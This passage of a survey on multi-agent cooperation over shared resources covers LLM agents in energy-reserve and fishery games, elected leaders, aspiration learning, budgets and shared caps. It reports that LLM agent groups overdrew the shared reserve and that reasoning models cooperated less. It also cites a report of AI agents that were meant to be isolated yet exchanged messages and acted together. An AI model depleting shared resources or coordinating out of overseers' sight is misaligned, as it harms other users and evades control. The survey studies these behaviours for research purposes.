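| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Self-interested users, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested users, γ = 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |

For each model, every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. At 1.2 with slow regrowth, 29 of 30 groups practically emptied the reserve, on average between rounds 14 and 20. They had to buy more than 93% of their grid energy in the second half of the run, so the same agents that overdrew the reserve bore the later expense.

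### Did the agents act as if they were impatient?

The last two rows of the table are calculations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues searched for an equilibrium among households that each maximise their own discounted service, where buying a kilowatt-hour from the grid counts as twice as bad as switching one off. These households preserve the reserve at a discount factor of γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.90 they drain it at ratios of 1.1 and 1.2, much as the language models did. The researchers conclude that the groups of language models behaved like "impatient optimisers", but stress that this describes how the reserve changed over time and doesn't measure any discount factor inside the models.

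The agents could clearly have avoided the depletion. At a ratio of 1.2, the four households needed to save about 1.83 kWh a night between them, or 0.46 kWh each out of the 3 kWh they could switch off. Once the reserve was empty, each household was short by 2.75 kWh.

The comparison with impatient users is weaker. Four households with no foresight would store their whole surplus, switch nothing off and request exactly what they lack. Under the study's equations, their reserve gaps would be 0.356 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.582 at 1.2, the same as those of the users with γ = 0.90. In these conditions, the benchmark users apparently show no restraint once γ has fallen to 0.90. Grok's close match with them therefore doesn't show whether it discounts the future by 10% per round or ignores it.

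The fast-regrowth condition distinguishes impatience from a lack of foresight. Users with γ = 0.90 hold back enough in this condition to keep the gap at 0.193, while those without foresight reach about 0.72 if the extra demand is spread equally. Grok's groups reached 0.717, and the other two models were also far above 0.193. For Grok at least, covering tonight's shortage without planning ahead fits the results in all three conditions better than any fixed γ near 0.90.

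Grok's agents did respond once the reserve was empty. At a ratio of 1.2, households that never switched anything off would have bought about 112 kWh from the grid over the run. Grok's groups bought 28 kWh on average, so they must have switched off much of their flexible demand.

Users in the benchmark can't change plans this way, because they have to switch off the same fraction of their flexible demand in every round. A household that could change plans could draw all it needs at first, and later switch off appliances at half the cost of grid energy. Emptying the reserve would then hurt it less, so it might need a γ above 0.95 to prefer restraint. The calculation is good evidence that self-interest doesn't have to drain the reserve, but weaker evidence about how much patience is enough.

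Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each have produced this result. The agents also had no record of past rounds, so they could not see the reserve falling. At a ratio of 1.2, they could have calculated that a quarter of the first inflow was 2.29 kWh, less than the 2.75 kWh each agent needed. Showing them the history, or giving them the result of that calculation, would help to separate the explanations.

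High reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose gap at a ratio of 1.2 fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's and Grok's gaps hardly changed or rose slightly. Two of the three models are small, cheap versions, and the main runs used low effort, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems of 2026. The reserve also refills fastest when it is half full, as a fishery does but a real battery doesn't. Still, the experiment tests whether agents notice that a stock's regrowth depends on how much they leave in it, and most of these agents didn't act as if they had noticed.

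### Agents that talk and elect leaders

The best-known earlier test of this kind is GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents share a renewable resource and discuss how to manage it. Most groups failed to preserve the resource, but groups using larger models succeeded more often. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents in a later version of the apple game. These agents were inclined to cooperate but didn't seem to understand how to do it effectively.

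*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. In each of up to six cycles, candidates propose a harvesting policy, the other agents vote, everybody harvests in private, and the group then discusses the result. The stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum of 100 units. With the average factor of 2, eight agents can each take 6.25 units from a full stock and it will still recover fully.

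Across the models tested, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long. The researchers also appointed fixed leaders of four types. A prosocial leader values the group's return along with its own, an altruistic one puts the group first, an individualistic one looks after itself, and a competitive one also wants the others to get less. For eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful, the averages were:

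| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |

A fixed prosocial leader did better than elections on every measure. Elections did better than fixed leaders only on average, because that average includes competitive and individualistic leaders. When a group doesn't know its candidates' motives, elections make it less likely to be stuck with a bad leader.

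Part of the gain may also come from which agents were in the group. Half of the agents in each group with an elected leader were candidates, and most of the candidate lists included altruistic or prosocial agents, which harvested little themselves. The groups without leaders had no such agents. When the candidates were mostly self-interested and the prompt allowed deception, GPT-4o groups with an elected leader harvested 122 units, hardly more than the 118 harvested without one. A fairer comparison would put the same agents in both kinds of group and change only whether they vote.

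### Hundreds of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reached groups of 256 agents by asking each model for a strategy only once. The model, told to be either selfish or collective, described the strategy in words and then turned it into a program. In their resource game, an agent takes either a normal share of the stock or a double one. If everyone takes a normal share, half the stock remains and grows back to full capacity, but if everyone takes a double share, the stock runs out and never grows back.

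One agent's choice affects the shared stock less in a larger group. Starting from a full stock, a single agent that takes a double share lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of 4, but by 0.8% in a group of 64. The agent doubles its own catch for that round in both cases, so it has much less incentive to avoid the damage in the larger group.

The effect of group size differed between models. Groups that used only the collective strategies of Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every size. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups of 4 with any mix of strategies, but in groups of 64 even its collective strategies achieved only about half of the possible welfare, which a test with only four agents would not have shown.

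Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of more successful users. In the resource game, the results after 2,000 rounds of copying were:

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who chose a collective instruction | 56% | 19% |
| Welfare, from worst possible (0%) to best (100%) | 91% | 15% |

Some small groups consist entirely of collective agents by chance. These groups do so well that others copy them, even though a selfish agent usually beats a collective one within a mixed group. This very rarely happens among 64 agents. The simulated users paid attention only to payoffs, and the programs couldn't communicate or be rewritten during a game, so the percentages aren't forecasts for real assistants.

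How a group divides what grows back can also determine whether its members keep contributing. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulate agents that contribute to overlapping local pools, which grow and are then shared out. Equal shares drove cooperation almost to zero, since agents that contributed nothing received as much as the rest. Shares in proportion to contributions kept about half of the agents cooperating, but inequality was high, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned rule that accounted for each agent's position in the network brought cooperation close to 100% and lowered the coefficient to about 0.3.

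## What limits on each agent do, and do not do, to the group

An agent may have modest goals, plan only one step ahead, reason poorly or have a small budget. Each of these limits changes how it treats its neighbours, but the effect often depends on the neighbours' limits too, so a limited agent is not necessarily easy to share resources with.

### Agents that settle for enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for a search that stops at the first good enough option. Aspiration learning applies this idea to games. Each agent has a target payoff, called its aspiration. It repeats its last action if the payoff was at least the aspiration, and otherwise it switches. The agent doesn't need to know the rules of the game or even that other agents exist.

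Suppose two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. Mutual cooperation (CC) pays 3 each, mutual defection (DD) pays 1 each, and if only one agent defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. What happens next depends on their aspiration:

| Start | Aspiration 0.5 | Aspiration 2 | Aspiration 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | stay at CC | stay at CC | DD, CC, DD, … |
| One defects | DD, then stay | DD, CC, then stay | DD, CC, DD, … |
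| Both defect | stay at DD | CC, then stay | CC, DD, CC, … |

Lower aspirations help the group only if they stay above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. With an aspiration of 3.5, the agents never settle and average a payoff of 2 each. With 2, they reach mutual cooperation within two steps from any start. With 0.5, a payoff of 1 satisfies them, so they can stay in mutual defection forever.

An agent's results also depend on its partner. If one agent has an aspiration of 2 and the other 3.5, they cycle through three outcomes, and the agent with the higher aspiration averages 2.67 while the other averages 1.33. Both would get 3 if the higher aspiration were lowered. Against a partner that always defects, an agent with a fixed aspiration of 2 keeps switching between cooperating and defecting. It averages 0.5, while the defector averages 2.5.

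In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) let agents' aspirations change with experience. An agent whose payoff falls short of its aspiration switches actions with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall, and small random shocks occasionally move its aspiration. They prove that if aspirations change slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both agents end up cooperating most of the time.

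Shocks affect mutual defection and mutual cooperation differently. Suppose both agents defect and have come to expect 1. If a shock raises one agent's aspiration, it tries cooperating, which gives its partner a payoff of 4 and raises the partner's aspiration too. Once both defect again and get 1 each, both are dissatisfied, and if they switch to cooperating in the same round, each gets 3. A shock during mutual cooperation also leads to mutual defection, but both agents then get far less than they expect and soon try cooperating again. Restoring mutual cooperation can take a while, because they have to switch in the same round. If dissatisfied agents with a fixed aspiration of 2 switch half the time, getting from mutual defection to mutual cooperation takes eight rounds on average.

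Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, describe a similar recovery in a model where agents gradually shift probability towards actions that gave high payoffs. One agent tries defecting, gets a high payoff and becomes more likely to defect. Its partner also becomes more likely to defect, because cooperating has just given it a low payoff. Both then defect, get low payoffs and move back towards cooperation. The pattern looks like deliberate retaliation, although neither agent plans it.

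This works only if the agents keep meeting each other. In a large population with random partners, a defector has usually moved on before its victim responds, so it keeps the gain. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) study such a population in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* and, as the title indicates, find only partial cooperation. Many agents drawing on one pool are probably closer to this case than to the fixed pair, because when one agent overuses the pool, most of the response falls on the other agents.

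Noisy payoffs can also disrupt cooperation. Suppose two agents with an aspiration of 2 are cooperating, and one misreads its payoff of 3 as 1. It defects, and they need two rounds to return to cooperation. In those rounds, the agent that misread its payoff gets 4 and then 1, while its partner gets 0 and then 1, so the partner bears most of the loss. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that many engineering systems have noisy payoffs but that earlier work on aspiration learning had not examined them.

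### More agents, and agents that exploit them

Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, tested the rule in larger groups. Each agent divides M units of a resource between a private goal and a group goal. The average reward is 1 if everybody gives everything to the group and 0 if nobody gives anything. The only equilibrium of a single round is for nobody to give anything. In one of the study's settings, with two agents that have one unit each, a lone contributor gets −0.25 and its partner gets 1.25, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

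Dissatisfied agents chose their next division at random. Aspirations started high and typically moved 1% of the way towards the latest payoff each round. Over 500 games, pairs of these agents contributed nearly the full amount on average. Ordinary Q-learners usually settled on contributing nothing.

The advantage shrank as groups grew. With ten agents and a moderate number of units, the average reward approached 0.5, the same as if agents divided their units at random. This is probably because all the agents have to find the good outcome at the same time. If dissatisfied agents choose randomly between giving and keeping one unit, two agents both give in one round out of 4, but ten all give in only one round out of 1,024. Before that happens, their aspirations may drop so low that they accept a worse outcome.

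Adjustable aspirations protect an agent against partners that always defect. The agent's aspiration falls until the payoff from mutual defection is good enough, and then it defects too. But a cleverer partner can exploit the adjustment. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2008) give an example in which the learner can guarantee itself 2 with a safe action, while a risky action yields either 4 or −9. The opponent first lets the learner get 3 from the safe action, which raises its aspiration above 2. The opponent then lowers the payoff to 2, which is no longer good enough, and when the learner tries the risky action, it loses 9.

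Slow adjustment limits the damage. If λ is the weight on the old aspiration α and r is the latest payoff, the rule is

α ← λα + (1 − λ)r

Over a long run, the average payoff must equal the average aspiration, because otherwise the aspiration would keep rising or falling. A loss of 9 lowers an aspiration of 2 to 0.9 if λ is 0.9, but only to 1.89 if λ is 0.99. When the aspiration adjusts slowly, the opponent therefore has to allow the learner many good rounds between losses. In some games the learner is still exploited, and eventually settles on an action that pays less than it could guarantee itself. Crandall and Goodrich add learned shocks to the aspirations and prove that this change prevents such exploitation in every repeated matrix game.

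### Another meaning of "satisfied"

Some researchers call an agent satisfied when its policy is a best response, or nearly one, to the others' policies. A satisfied agent can therefore have a lower payoff than a dissatisfied one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, two cooperating agents are dissatisfied because each could gain 1 more by defecting, while two defecting agents are satisfied.

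In *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021), each independent learner in a Markov game keeps its policy if no alternative would improve its return by more than a tolerance ε, and may otherwise switch to any policy. The paper proves that some sequence of such changes leads from any starting point to an approximate equilibrium in two-player games and in symmetric games of any size, where all agents have the same options and payoffs. In the symmetric games, the paper's learning algorithm reaches such an equilibrium with high probability if every agent uses it.

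*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) extends the existence result to every finite matrix game. The proof constructs a path along which more agents become dissatisfied before all of them are satisfied. Matching Pennies shows why this helps. If both players show heads, the player who wants a match is satisfied and can't change strategy. Suppose the other switches to showing tails 60% of the time. This improves its result but isn't its best response, so both players are now dissatisfied. Both can then change strategy, and their next step can reach the equilibrium, where each shows heads half the time. If the second player had switched to tails all the time, the two could have kept switching in turn forever.

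Even if such a path exists, learners may take a long time to find it, and it may end at a bad equilibrium. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection for any ε below 1. If ε is 1 or more, no agent has a reason to change, so the agents stay wherever they start.

Tolerance can also mean accepting any action that is among one's k best, given what the others do. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) proves that with k = 2, all but a tiny share of games have an outcome that satisfies every agent, and that the exceptions become exponentially rarer as the number of agents grows. Guaranteeing such an outcome in every game requires a much larger k. If each agent has ten actions, k must be at least 6 for two agents and at least 8 for four. However, mutual defection can also satisfy every agent in this sense.

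### Short horizons and missing memory

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with a short horizon has less reason to fear retaliation. The earlier threshold of 1/3 for permanent punishment is (T − R)/(T − P) in the notation for social dilemmas. Milder or slower punishments deter only more patient agents:

| Punishment | Smallest γ that deters defection |
|---|---|
| One round of mutual defection, then cooperation again | 0.50 |
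| Two rounds, then cooperation again | 0.37 |
| Permanent, starting in the next round | 0.33 |
| Permanent, after five rounds of undetected defection | 0.80 |
| Permanent, after ten rounds of undetected defection | 0.90 |

Delayed detection raises the patience threshold for cooperation the most. If agents see only a monthly total, even fairly patient ones may find overuse worthwhile. These thresholds only determine when cooperation can be an equilibrium, so learners may not cooperate even if they are patient enough.

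In a repeated matrix game, an agent without memory can't retaliate. Its probability of cooperating is the same whatever its partner did last time, so the partner's best response is to defect, even at γ = 0.99. Remembering one round is enough to change this. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's previous move, deters defection in this game at the same γ of 1/3 as permanent punishment. An aspiration learner remembers only its own last action, payoff and aspiration, but it can still stop cooperating after its partner defects. A shared stock can also act as a memory because past overuse leaves it lower. Agents that see only the stock can respond to the overuse, although they can't tell who took too much.

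A known final round causes a different problem. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so self-interested agents defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) describe defection throughout as the only equilibrium outcome of such games, but examine an exception in which cooperation gradually makes defecting less attractive. If defecting eventually becomes unprofitable, agents may cooperate even in late rounds, and the threat of ending that cooperation can deter earlier defections.

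Patience alone may not be enough in large groups. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues used, each agent has one unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all agents. In a group of four, a contributor gets back only half of each unit it contributes, so keeping the unit is better in any single round. Yet each agent would get 2 units if all four contributed and only 1 if all four kept theirs.

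If everyone stops contributing for good as soon as anyone keeps a unit, the threat deters defection once γ reaches 0.33 in a group of four and 0.49 in a group of 64, a modest difference. But if each agent makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, somebody makes one in 4% of rounds in the small group and 47% in the large one, so the large group would soon stop contributing by accident. More forgiving rules can allow cooperation to survive such mistakes, but they also deter defection less.

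### Does better reasoning reduce cooperation?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) suggests that more reasoning can make a language model less cooperative. In a one-round public goods game, GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 20% of the time. The two models differ in other ways too, but GPT-4o also contributed less often when the prompt made it reason step by step or reflect on its decision.

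*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) used a repeated game in which agents could choose a group with or without sanctions. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, while reasoning models such as the o1 series had trouble sustaining it.

In a single round, an agent that wants only its own points is right to keep the unit, so better reasoning makes it better at pursuing that goal. In a repeated game, however, low cooperation can also leave the reasoning models worse off. An agent that works out why defecting earns more points now, but not how the others will respond later, has reasoned too little. These were early reasoning models, and newer ones may behave differently.

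The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the shared energy reserve described earlier, high reasoning effort greatly improved one model's conservation but did little for two others. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), mainly using Gemini Pro, found that the instructions could greatly change the outcome. In one of their games, agents bid for a resource, and each gets a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. When two agents each value the whole resource at 2, the equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5, which leaves each with a net payoff of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half each, and their net payoffs rise to 0.9.

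Agents instructed to maximise their payoff in the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents whose instructions covered several rounds changed their actions slowly and cautiously. Pairs approached the best joint outcome when the prompt also explained that lower bids would benefit everybody. In one run, an agent bid 0.1 while its partner bid 0.2. The agent kept its bid at 0.1 because it was already earning 0.57, more than at the equilibrium, and expected its partner to lower its bid too.

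Yao and colleagues describe this as a tendency to cooperate, but much of it came from the prompt, which recommended signalling with a low bid, matching low bids and punishing high ones. The experiment shows that the model can carry out such a strategy over several rounds, but not that it can find one unaided. The agents also gave less weight to joint welfare as the last round approached, as the argument from the final round suggests. In larger groups, they approached the best outcome only when they could see each other's individual bids, not just the total.

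Willis and colleagues used low reasoning effort throughout, so their study can't compare strong reasoning with weak reasoning. It does show that groups can fail without much of it. Besides the shared stock and the public goods game, they tested a collective risk game, in which everyone gets a benefit if at least half of the group contributes. Simulated users again copied the models and instructions of more successful users, with these results:

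| Game and group size | Users who chose a collective instruction | Welfare, from worst (0%) to best (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods, 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 9% | 23% |

Before any copying, agents with collective instructions often contributed too much in the collective risk game. Once half of the group has contributed, another contribution uses up one of the contributor's units and helps nobody. The agents couldn't talk to each other, so even willing contributors had no way to agree on who should give.

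### Bidders with private budgets

Advertising auctions provide a well-studied case of a limited allowance. A bidder has a fixed budget for many auctions, and learns how much to bid without spending it too early. Balseiro and Gur, in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* (2019), study a simple rule for auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that values an item at v bids v/(1 + μ), where μ is a multiplier. After each auction it changes the multiplier in proportion to the difference between what it spent and its budget per auction:

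μ ← μ + step size × (amount spent − budget per auction)

The multiplier μ can't fall below zero. Suppose a bidder has 100 to spend over 1,000 auctions, or 0.10 per auction, and μ is 0.5. It bids 0.40 for an item it values at 0.60. With a step size of 0.05, if it wins and pays 0.30, μ rises to 0.51 and it bids slightly less next time. If it loses, μ falls to 0.495.

Balseiro and Gur prove that in a stable environment, this rule does nearly as well in the long run as the best plan made with hindsight. If all bidders use it, then under certain conditions their multipliers settle, and in large markets nobody can gain much by switching to another rule. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2023), prove a guarantee that holds even if the multipliers never settle. Over many auctions, the bidders achieve at least about half of the best possible "liquid welfare", which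 counts each bidder's gain only up to its budget. A bidder with a small budget therefore counts for little, however much it values the items, so the guarantee allows poor bidders to get very little and doesn't extend to social welfare as defined here.

Private budgets can also create a new way to interfere, in which one bidder drives up the price another pays so that it has less left for later auctions. Suppose two identical items are sold one after the other. Bidder A values each at 10 and has a budget of 10, while bidder B values each at 6. A always bids its value, or all its remaining money if that is less. If B stays out of the first auction, A gets the first item for nothing and the second for 6. If B bids 9 in the first auction, A wins but pays 9, which leaves it only 1, so B gets the second item for 1. Pacing makes this riskier for B, because if A bids less, B could win the first item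 and pay more than 6 for it.

### Limits on each agent don't limit the total

In these auctions, the budgets don't keep total use within the supply. The auctioneer does that, by selling only the items that exist. Without something like an auctioneer, private budgets can add up to more than is available. If agent i may use at most bᵢ and the supply is S, the budgets guarantee that total use stays within the supply only when

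b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ S

Suppose a garage has a 15-kilowatt connection and three cars, each with a 7-kilowatt fuse. Together the cars can draw 21 kilowatts without any of them exceeding its own limit, so the fuses may fail to protect the connection even when they all work.

The number of agents matters as much as the limit on each. A website that can serve 1,000 requests per second can handle 50 crawlers that each make 10 requests per second, but 150 of them will overload it. Willis and colleagues mention a real case in which crawlers collecting training data for language models brought down small code-hosting sites. The crawlers were only competing for data, but their combined traffic had much the same effect as a deliberate attack.

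Limited wants add up in the same way. If the garage can deliver 100 kilowatt-hours overnight and each car needs 30 to be satisfied, it can satisfy three cars but not four. Four aspiration learners with fixed targets of 30 would keep changing their behaviour without ever all being satisfied. Radio transmitters with fixed targets for signal quality can even keep raising their power in response to each other. If the targets can fall, the cars may settle, though some may not have enough charge for the next day's trip.

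A short planning horizon or weak reasoning does not limit how much an agent uses. An agent with a short horizon tends to take more from a stock, and one that reasons poorly about regrowth may take too much by mistake. A small network does not reliably make an agent more cooperative either, since it reduced beam use in Gathering but increased lone hunting in Wolfpack.

Budgets that are safe today can become unsafe if the resource is a stock. In the lake with four agents, a limit of 2 units per agent per round lets the stock recover from 28 units but not from 24. After a bad season, agents that obey the same limit can empty the lake.

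Setting the budgets low enough for the worst case can slow agents down even when there is power to spare. With 5-kilowatt fuses, the three cars can never overload the connection, but a car that needs 14 kilowatt-hours takes 2.8 hours instead of 2, even when it charges alone. If each car charges a third of the time, independently of the others, all three charge together only about 4% of the time, so the smaller fuses slow every charge to prevent a fairly rare overload. If a fourth car arrives, the cars can overload the connection again.

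### Agents can pool what they have

Limits on each agent also don't stop the group from exceeding them when agents can combine their allowances. Two bidders with 10 each can together buy a licence that costs 15, which neither could buy alone. Ten programs that can each check 1,000 delivery routes per minute can check 10,000 per minute if they divide the list. Three cars, each with a 7-kilowatt fuse, can pass their charge to one large battery, which receives up to 21 kilowatts, ignoring losses.

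In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described AI agents that were supposed to be isolated but exchanged messages and acted together.

Whether pooling resources harms anyone depends on what the agents do with them and who else needs them. The two delivery vans in an earlier example halved their driving by exchanging parcels, and a ban on exchange would have prevented that. But testing each agent alone will miss what the group can do. Someone who tests one 7-kilowatt car won't see that three of them can draw 21 kilowatts together, and someone who tests one bidder with a budget of 10 won't see that two of them can outbid a rival with 15.

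## One cap on total use: equilibria, prices and who gives way

In the garage with three fuses, nothing limited what the cars drew together. A shared cap limits that total directly.

Suppose a bakery and a laundry share a building, and each has a learning program that decides how much electrical power to draw. If the bakery draws x kilowatts and the laundry draws y, their gains are

- bakery: 8x − x²/2
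- laundry: 6y − y²/2

A little more power is worth 8 − x per kilowatt to the bakery and 6 − y to the laundry. With unlimited power, neither affects the other. The bakery therefore draws 8 kilowatts and gains 32, while the laundry draws 6 kilowatts and gains 18, for a total gain of 50.

Now suppose the building's connection can deliver only 10 kilowatts. Private budgets of 5 kilowatts each keep the total within the supply and give gains of 27.5 and 17.5, or 45 in total. The bakery can draw 5 kilowatts whatever the laundry does, so the two programs still don't interact, and each can learn as though it were alone.

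However, fixed budgets can't adjust to demand. At 5 kilowatts each, a little more power is worth 3 per kilowatt to the bakery but only 1 to the laundry. Budgets of 6 and 4 would raise the total gain to 46, but whoever sets them has to know this in advance. If the laundry wants only 2 kilowatts on a quiet day, budgets of 5 each leave 3 kilowatts unused, and the bakery gains 27.5. Under a shared cap, x + y ≤ 10, the bakery could draw 8 kilowatts that day and gain 32.

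### Many equilibria under one cap

A shared cap changes the definition of equilibrium, because each agent's options now depend on what the others choose. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a joint choice that respects the cap and from which no agent can gain by a change that still respects it, given what the others do. If xᵢ is agent i's use, x₋ᵢ is everyone else's and S is the cap, the condition is

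Uᵢ(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every xᵢ′ that keeps total use within S.

In the building, any joint choice that leaves power unused fails this test, because the bakery and the laundry together want 14 kilowatts and at least one of them would take more. When they use exactly 10, neither can increase its use. Neither wants to reduce it either, as long as the bakery has at most 8 and the laundry at most 6. Every split with x between 4 and 8 is therefore an equilibrium:

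| Bakery's power | Laundry's power | Bakery's gain | Laundry's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| 5 | 5 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 45 |
| 6 | 4 | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| 7 | 3 | 31.5 | 13.5 | 45 |
| 8 | 2 | 32 | 10 | 42 |

The total gain is 46 − (x − 6)², so it falls equally on both sides of the best split. Which split the programs reach may depend on which one starts learning first. If the bakery's program is already drawing 8 kilowatts when the laundry's begins to learn, the laundry's can draw only the remaining 2.

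### When the agents exceed the cap

The definition rules out joint choices above the cap, but real agents can make them. Suppose a circuit breaker cuts off both businesses whenever they together demand more than 10 kilowatts, leaving both with zero gain. All the splits in the table remain equilibria. But it is also an equilibrium for each business to demand more than 10 kilowatts, because neither can restore the power by changing its demand alone. Independent learners will find this equilibrium hard to leave, since every action that one of them tries alone earns zero.

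With this breaker, two programs that ignored each other would demand 8 and 6 kilowatts and get nothing. Every split in the table therefore counts as cooperation under the earlier definition, even the one that leaves the laundry with 2 kilowatts. The programs also interfere with each other, because at the best split each gains 2 less than it could alone.

The building could enforce the cap by scaling down all demands in proportion instead of cutting everyone off, but this rewards exaggeration. When the laundry asks for 6 kilowatts, the bakery gets 5.7 if it asks for 8 and 7.7 if it asks for 20.

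The blackout is related to a problem in the theory. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) explains that Gerard Debreu's 1952 proof that equilibria exist in such games assumed that every agent always has an allowed choice. This assumption fails in the building, because if the laundry demands 11 kilowatts, the bakery can do nothing to keep the total within the cap. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) does not need that assumption. It requires instead that all agents face the same constraint and that any mixture of two allowed joint choices is also allowed. The building's cap meets this requirement. For example, the splits (4, 6) and (8, 2) are allowed, and so is their midpoint, (6, 4).

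### A common price

We can choose among the equilibria by putting a price λ on each kilowatt. The bakery's program then maximises 8x − x²/2 − λx, so it draws 8 − λ, and the laundry's draws 6 − λ. Together they draw 14 − 2λ, which equals 10 when λ = 2. At that price the bakery draws 6 kilowatts and the laundry draws 4. This split has the highest total gain because a little more power is worth 2 per kilowatt to both, so moving power from one to the other can't raise the total.

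The price can be just a penalty that the programs subtract from their rewards during training, so nobody has to pay any money. The gains in the table exclude this penalty.

An equilibrium in which the cap has the same price for everyone is called a variational equilibrium. In *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026) consider these equilibria economically meaningful for that reason. In the other splits, the agents face different prices. The bakery stops at 8 kilowatts if its price is 0 and at 4 kilowatts if its price is 4. The laundry's price is 4 minus the bakery's.

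Rosen's normalized equilibrium fixes the ratio between these prices. If the gains satisfy a strict form of concavity, there is exactly one equilibrium for each ratio. Roughly, an agent's marginal gain must depend more strongly on its own use than on other agents' use. This holds in the building, where the bakery's marginal gain falls as the bakery draws more and doesn't depend on the laundry's use. Rosen also showed that if agents keep adjusting their use in the direction that raises their own gains, while staying within the constraint, they approach this equilibrium from any starting point.

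### Finding the price by trial and error

A building manager who doesn't know the gain functions can still find the price. The manager announces a price, waits for the programs to adapt, measures total use and changes the price in proportion to the excess:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(total use − cap))

Here λ is the multiplier and β is the step size. The auction bidders in the previous section used a similar rule, but each had its own multiplier, which responded only to its own spending. Here a single multiplier responds to everybody's use. The same rule can put a price on tokens for language-model agents or on radio transmitters' power. With β = 0.25, the building goes through these rounds:

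| Round | Price | Bakery | Laundry | Total | Excess | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 4 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 2 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 11 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 6.25 | 4.25 | 10.5 | 0.5 | +0.125 |

The excess halves in every round but never reaches zero. That may be acceptable if the cap is a monthly energy allowance, but if it is a circuit breaker's limit, the breaker would trip every time.

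With a step size of β = 0.5, the price reaches 2 in a single step, but with β = 1 it alternates forever between 0 and 4, and total use swings between 14 and 6 kilowatts. The table also assumes that both programs fully adapt before each price change. If they learn slowly, the price keeps rising while they are still responding to the last increase, and it can overshoot even with a small step.

### Private budgets that change

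The building can also keep private budgets and adjust them from time to time. If it starts with 5 kilowatts each and each time moves a little power to whichever business values it more, the budgets approach 6 and 4, and the total never exceeds 10. But the manager needs to know what extra power is worth to each business, and a business that exaggerates would get more.

Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks*, use this approach for mobile devices that can process tasks themselves or send them to a shared server. Sending a task is attractive for a device when no others do so, but the server slows down for everyone when many do. Each device gets a limit on how often it may use the server. The method works at three speeds:

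1. Each device learns a policy for its current limit and its current multiplier.
2. More slowly, it adjusts that multiplier until the policy respects the limit.
3. More slowly still, all the devices update their limits together to improve the performance of the whole system.

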